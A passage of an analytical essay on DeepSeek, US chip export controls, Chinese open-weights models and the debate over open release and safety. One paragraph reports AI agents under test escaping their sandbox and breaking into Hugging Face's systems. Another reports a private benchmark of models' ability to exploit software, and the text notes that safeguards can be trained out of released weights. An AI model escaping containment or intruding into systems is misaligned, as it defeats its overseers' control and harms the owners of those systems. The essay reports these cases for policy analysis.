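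In October 2023 the department dropped the test for connection speed and began judging chips mainly on computing performance, which barred further sales of the H800. DeepSeek could keep using the H800s it already had. According to TMTPost, an Nvidia spokesperson told CNBC after the crash that DeepSeek's computing fully complied with the controls. If so, V3 is better evidence of the gap in the first rules than of the effect of the tightened ones, which had been in force for little more than a year when DeepSeek released the model.

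### Did scarcity make DeepSeek efficient?

Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, argued that US export controls had inadvertently spurred Chinese innovation. In an article that Kahn quotes, she called China's gains in efficiency "a direct response" to the controls. DeepSeek's V3 offers some direct support for this view, since its engineers had to work around the H800's connections, which were slow only because of the rules.

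Other savings have less to do with the controls. Mixture-of-experts saves money for anyone, and Mistral was using it in France without facing a chip ban. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, described V3 as "an expected point on an ongoing cost reduction curve" in an essay quoted by Newcomer. Amodei supports export controls and runs a competitor, but costs had been falling at American companies too. Scarcity probably pushed DeepSeek to find some savings sooner, but it would have wanted others anyway.

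Even if scarcity did make DeepSeek more efficient, the controls could still be holding it back. If one developer has 10,000 GPUs and another has 120,000, and both adopt a method that gets ten times as much from each chip, the second still has twelve times the computing power of the first. DeepSeek published its methods, so American companies could use them too. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, argued similarly at the time that developers can always use more computing power to run more experiments, make more attempts at each problem and build better agents.

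The limit matters most once a model has many users. ChinaTalk's founder Jordan Schneider said in a 2026 CFR interview, *The Real AI Race Isn’t About Models. It’s About Compute*, that training a model takes much less computing power than running it at scale. He estimated that the rest of the world had ten to twelve times as much computing power as China, and expected a similar ratio for the next five years. But he thought the best Chinese models were only five or six months behind. If both estimates are about right, the controls have done little to stop China from training strong models and may do much more to limit how widely it can run them.

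Whether the export controls count as a success depends on their aim. Lee argued that if the aim was to keep militarily useful AI from China's armed forces, DeepSeek's low training cost made it look unachievable. An army may need only one good model and a modest number of chips. Supporters such as Schneider cared more about the long-term competition between the US and Chinese economies, in which a shortage of chips for inference could hurt China for years. Lee accepted that the controls might work for that purpose but doubted that they were worth the ill will.

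### Did the shortage slow DeepSeek down?

Liang Wenfeng told the Chinese outlet Waves in 2024 that DeepSeek's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Participants in the closed-door discussion of January 2025 took a similar view. They thought DeepSeek had about 10,000 older A100 chips and perhaps 3,000 H800s bought before the ban, according to Geopolitechs' *An Informative Closed-Door Discussion on DeepSeek*. They said the company had put everything into a narrow focus, abandoning many other directions, and might have achieved more with 100,000 or 200,000 GPUs.

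Alexandr Wang, then head of the American company Scale AI, said that DeepSeek had secretly obtained about 50,000 H100s. The participants rejected this figure. Patel's estimate was also above 50,000, but it covered all Hopper chips, including types that Nvidia could sell legally in China. The disagreement affects how to judge the controls. DeepSeek would be an example of a company working under a real constraint if it had 13,000 older or weakened chips, but mainly an example of poor enforcement if it had 50,000 smuggled H100s. Neither side published evidence that could settle the matter.

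DeepSeek's problems with Huawei's chips are better evidence that US export controls slowed the company. The *Financial Times* reported that these problems were the main reason DeepSeek missed its planned May 2025 release of R1's successor. However, the Chinese authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's chips, so American rules were not the only cause of the delay.

### Chip sales to China after R1

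Washington has since both tightened and loosened its controls. In April 2025 the Trump administration began to require licences for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China after the H800 ban, and in July it said it would grant them. In December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the proceeds. In January 2026 the Commerce Department replaced its presumption against such sales with case-by-case review. The H200 has more memory and faster connections than the H800, which Washington had barred from sale to China in 2023.

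The same month, The Information reported that China had told technology companies to halt their H200 orders. For a time, the Chinese government was also restricting the supply of Nvidia chips. The argument in Washington continued after the January rule. That summer, Schneider described to CFR "a lot of hand-wringing" over whether to export the chips at all.

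## Open weights, the US–China race and safety

According to Podwise's summary, Hongjun's guests on E179 gave two practical reasons for open release: it lowers the cost of starting an AI company and lets other developers build on the work. The show's forecast about GPU demand is also based on lower startup costs, but open release could reduce those costs even if the forecast proved wrong.

A start-up that downloads a model doesn't have to pay to train one, but it still has to run the model, and the best open models have become much larger. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times as many as V3. According to Willison (2026), its files take up 1.56 terabytes. Loading them would fill the memory of about twelve Nvidia H200 chips, and answering requests would take more. Most start-ups would therefore rent access. On the day Moonshot released the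 weights, seven companies were selling K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter, but most charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written.

K3's licence also restricts who can build on the model. A company that sells access to AI models needs a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over any twelve months. Moonshot calls K3 "open weight" and avoids "open source". DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which has no such condition, so the guests' argument fits R1 better than K3.

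### Why companies give models away

A later guest on the show, Nathan Lambert, had asked Chinese developers directly. Lambert, an American researcher who has helped build several open models, visited AI companies in Beijing and Hangzhou in April 2026. Chen Qian (陈茜), not Hongjun, interviewed him about the trip for Silicon Valley 101, and the interview appears in 虎嗅网's *美国AI研究员的中国之旅* (2026) ("An American AI researcher's journey in China"). Lambert found the companies pragmatic. Meituan, best known for food delivery, told him it had built a language model because its own AI agents needed one. Releasing the model mattered less to the company, though it brought useful feedback.

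Lily Ottinger of ChinaTalk came back from her own visits with a different impression. In *Kimi and Xi*, she says the researchers she met had learned a lot from open-source software and felt strongly about giving something back. Both accounts can be true, since researchers don't usually decide what their company releases. But if the executives are as pragmatic as Lambert found them, their companies could stop releasing weights once it is no longer useful to them. Alibaba kept its Qwen 3.7 Max model closed in May 2026, then decided in July to release the weights of its successor.

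In another of the show's 2026 conversations, Xu Dong, of Alibaba Cloud's Qianwen (Qwen) business, discussed whether AI pays off for the firms that adopt it. Alibaba Cloud sells computing power and access to models, so Xu had a commercial reason to be optimistic. Even free weights can bring the company customers, because many firms that want to use a large model will rent the machines to run it. The answer also matters to E179's argument, because cheap models help a start-up only if its customers get enough out of AI to keep paying.

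E249, released on 20 August 2026, covered using strong cloud models alongside local open ones such as DeepSeek. A company might, for example, send its hardest problems to the best model it can rent and keep routine or confidential work on its own machines. The August version of DeepSeek's V4 Pro takes up 893 gigabytes and needs a rack of expensive chips, but Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B runs on a good laptop. Qwen scored 52 on an index of general ability, compared with 53 for V4 Pro. Willison thought Qwen was excellent but found that by default it spends too long reasoning, which means a long wait on a laptop.

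### From R1 to Kimi K3

In January 2025, R1 matched OpenAI's o1 on a mathematics test, about four months after OpenAI released a preview of o1. But Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk said that in the months before the summer of 2026, American companies had been pulling further ahead of Chinese ones in both model quality and size. According to 虎嗅网's summary of Lambert's interview, published on 8 July, he thought the recognised gap would grow over the next twelve months to between six months and a year.

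Moonshot announced K3 eight days later. By 25 July, Lambert estimated the gap at three to five months, National Business Daily (每日经济新闻) reported.

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis combines the results of many tests into a single index. These were the leading scores when Moonshot launched an improved version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 23 October.

| Model | Developer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 58 |
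| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 55 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 53 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 53 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 53 |

According to Willison, no open-weights model had come this close to the top before. K3.1 Pro did not quite count as one yet because customers could use it only through Moonshot's service, but the company had promised to release the weights by 4 November.

The index probably overstates Moonshot's standing somewhat, because it covers only models that the public can use, and American companies have stronger ones in testing. Moonshot itself conceded in K3's technical report in July that the model still trailed the strongest closed American models overall, as Cai Cuihong, a professor at Fudan University, pointed out in Guancha.cn's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026).

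### What people mean by "the race"

Chan (2026) describes three contests in *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI*, a six-minute explainer for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. He begins with the race between OpenAI and Anthropic, calls the race between the United States and China bigger, and by the end describes a contest between "open innovation" and "closed control". All three contests are real, but they have different competitors, and the same event can help a side in one and hurt it in another.

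Companies compete for revenue, and Chinese developers earn much less of it than their models' popularity suggests. Their open models account for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face but less than 4% of what users spend on AI models through Vercel, a platform for web developers, according to 经济观察报's *中美AI产业未来的三种推演* (2026) ("Three projections for the future of the Chinese and American AI industries"). The two platforms have different users, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Low prices also hold spending down. In late July the Chinese models in OpenRouter's top ten processed more than four times as many tokens as the American ones, but if each token cost a tenth as much, they would have earned less than half as much revenue.

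For states, the race is about military and economic power and whose technology other countries adopt. Cai argues that both Trump administrations and the Biden administration treated China as America's most important competitor in AI. On 23 July, a week after K3's announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened Chinese open-model companies with sanctions. Cai warns that pushing them out could backfire by turning China's effort to catch up with closed American models into a contest between open ecosystems, where China is stronger.

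The dispute over openness also divides American companies. On 24 July Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others published a letter urging Washington not to restrict open-weights models too early, but Anthropic did not sign it. Nvidia sells chips whichever model wins, while Anthropic charges for access to its own models and argues that powerful ones need compulsory testing. The American government does not have to choose between open and closed models. In *美国AI“开源”转向，背后是一场应对中国崛起的“双轨竞争”* ("Behind America's turn to 'open source' AI, a 'dual-track' response to China's rise"), 孙 (2026) expects the United States to use closed models to stay ahead in ability and open ones to win over developers abroad.

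Chan's own evidence is mostly about adoption. He estimates that Chinese models offer about 90% of the ability of American ones at a fraction of the cost, and he argues that openness has helped them spread globally even though they are weaker. A country's models can therefore gain users without being the best or making much money for the companies that develop them.

### Does open release leave less time for testing?

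Lambert told Chen Qian that he follows AI largely because he expects it to bring many risks, especially social ones such as changes in how people get information. He was speaking about AI in general, and the arguments connecting open weights with safety come from people outside the show.

One argument concerns competitive pressure. A developer that is far ahead can spend months testing for dangerous behaviour and still release its model first. If its rivals are only three to five months behind, a three-month test uses up most or all of that lead. Open release can keep rivals close because they can study a strong model, adapt it and build on it without repeating the research.

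Many people inside the leading companies accept the part about competition. On 28 July 2026, 1,134 researchers and other staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other AI companies published a statement warning that AI research might soon be automated. 吕 (2026) reports in *硅谷推翻“闭源安全叙事”，2.8万亿参数中国大模型重构AI开放秩序* ("Silicon Valley overturns the 'closed is safe' story") that they said competition between companies and between countries left nobody willing to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to control the pace. The statement is good evidence that people in the industry feel this pressure, but it doesn't measure how much testing any company has skipped.

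Ottinger came away from her visits thinking that Chinese researchers would make their models only as safe as the law required, because they were short of computing power. If she is right, US chip controls affect safety in two opposing ways. They may lengthen the American lead, giving American companies more time to test, while leaving Chinese developers with less computing power for their own tests. Her account is an impression from conversations, though, and other companies may behave differently.

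The main objection is that restricting open weights would leave most of the rivalry in place. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all keep their leading models closed, and in October their best scores were within five points of one another. Each would still have two strong competitors if every Chinese developer stopped publishing weights. Chinese developers also have other ways to keep up, such as training on the answers of closed models. Chan thinks copying alone can't explain how close K3 came to the American leaders, and he also credits China's researchers and the resources behind them.

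Releasing weights openly probably shortens the best companies' lead, but there is little evidence of how much it shortens their testing. The case for restricting open release on these grounds would be stronger if the leading American companies had first agreed to slow down together, because a close open-weights rival would then be the obstacle to keeping that agreement.

### Are models safer when outsiders can inspect them?

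Supporters of open release argue that it makes AI safer. The July letter says that closed models can also be hacked or misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot see, and that concentrating advanced AI in a few closed models makes these risks worse. A researcher with a model's weights can examine its internal calculations, retrain it to fix a fault and run as many tests as the hardware allows. A customer of a closed model sees only its answers and has to rely on the developer to examine and fix it.

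An incident that month gave the signatories a good example. AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's security team then tried to use leading American models to analyse more than 17,000 records of the attack, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. The team completed the analysis by running GLM-5.2, an open-weights model from the Chinese company Zhipu, on its own machines.

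Hugging Face benefited from being able to run a capable model without someone else's filters, but attackers can do the same. Running a model freely is also different from inspecting it, and inspection has limits. As 孙 points out, most developers release weights without full information about the training, so outsiders will find it hard to work out where a fault came from.

Outsiders need good tests as well as open weights. *Beyond Kimi K3* (CISS, 2026), a Tsinghua University discussion hosted by Xiao Qian, covered whether open models can be global public goods and what new risks they bring as they grow more powerful. Its topic list pairs the value of third-party evaluation with a "worrying turn toward closed benchmarks". If developers keep their tests private, other researchers may be unable to check published results even with the weights.

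In September 2026, Anthropic's security researchers ran one such private test, using 100 tasks picked at random from an internal benchmark on exploiting software flaws. To succeed, a model had to achieve a full "control flow hijack", which means taking control of the instructions a program carries out next. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% of trials and Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview in 6%. GLM-5.2 and the older Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded.

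Anthropic competes with Zhipu and wants tighter rules on powerful models, so it had an interest in finding a threat. The gap between 4% and 6% is also too small to rank the two models with confidence. If each had tried every task once, the gap would be two tasks. The jump from zero is harder to dismiss, because both Chan and the ChinaTalk writers use Mythos as their yardstick for dangerous hacking ability. In July, Chan had said that a Chinese model of that level might be "around the corner", and on this one test, a Chinese model reached it about two months later.

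This makes the main objection to open release much more serious, which is that nobody can recall weights people have downloaded. The developer of a closed model can block a user, add a filter or withdraw the model. Once the weights are public, the developer can publish a safer version, but anyone can keep the old one and train its safeguards away.

According to Zakaria, the investor Kevin Xu counters that running a model of K3's size takes about a dozen GPUs and a couple of million dollars, which rules out most criminals. Cloud companies could refuse to serve the rest. Zakaria replied that the sum was "certainly not insurmountable" for an organisation or a rich individual. The barrier may not last long either. The laptop-sized Qwen that came within a point of V4 Pro in August has about one sixty-third as many parameters. Its score measures general ability rather than hacking, but if small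 models gain hacking skill at anything like that speed, defenders will have only a short time to fix their software before hardware costs stop being a barrier.

The best time to catch a dangerous model is therefore before its weights come out. With K3, that left eleven days between the announcement and the release. Zakaria saw no system in the Chinese government for spotting a model that could do serious damage, and said that once such a model is out, "it's out". His colleague Irene Zhang doubted that regulators were so poorly informed, since they are probably in close contact with the companies. In a speech that month, Xi Jinping had encouraged open source but also called for early warning of risks and lasting human control of AI.
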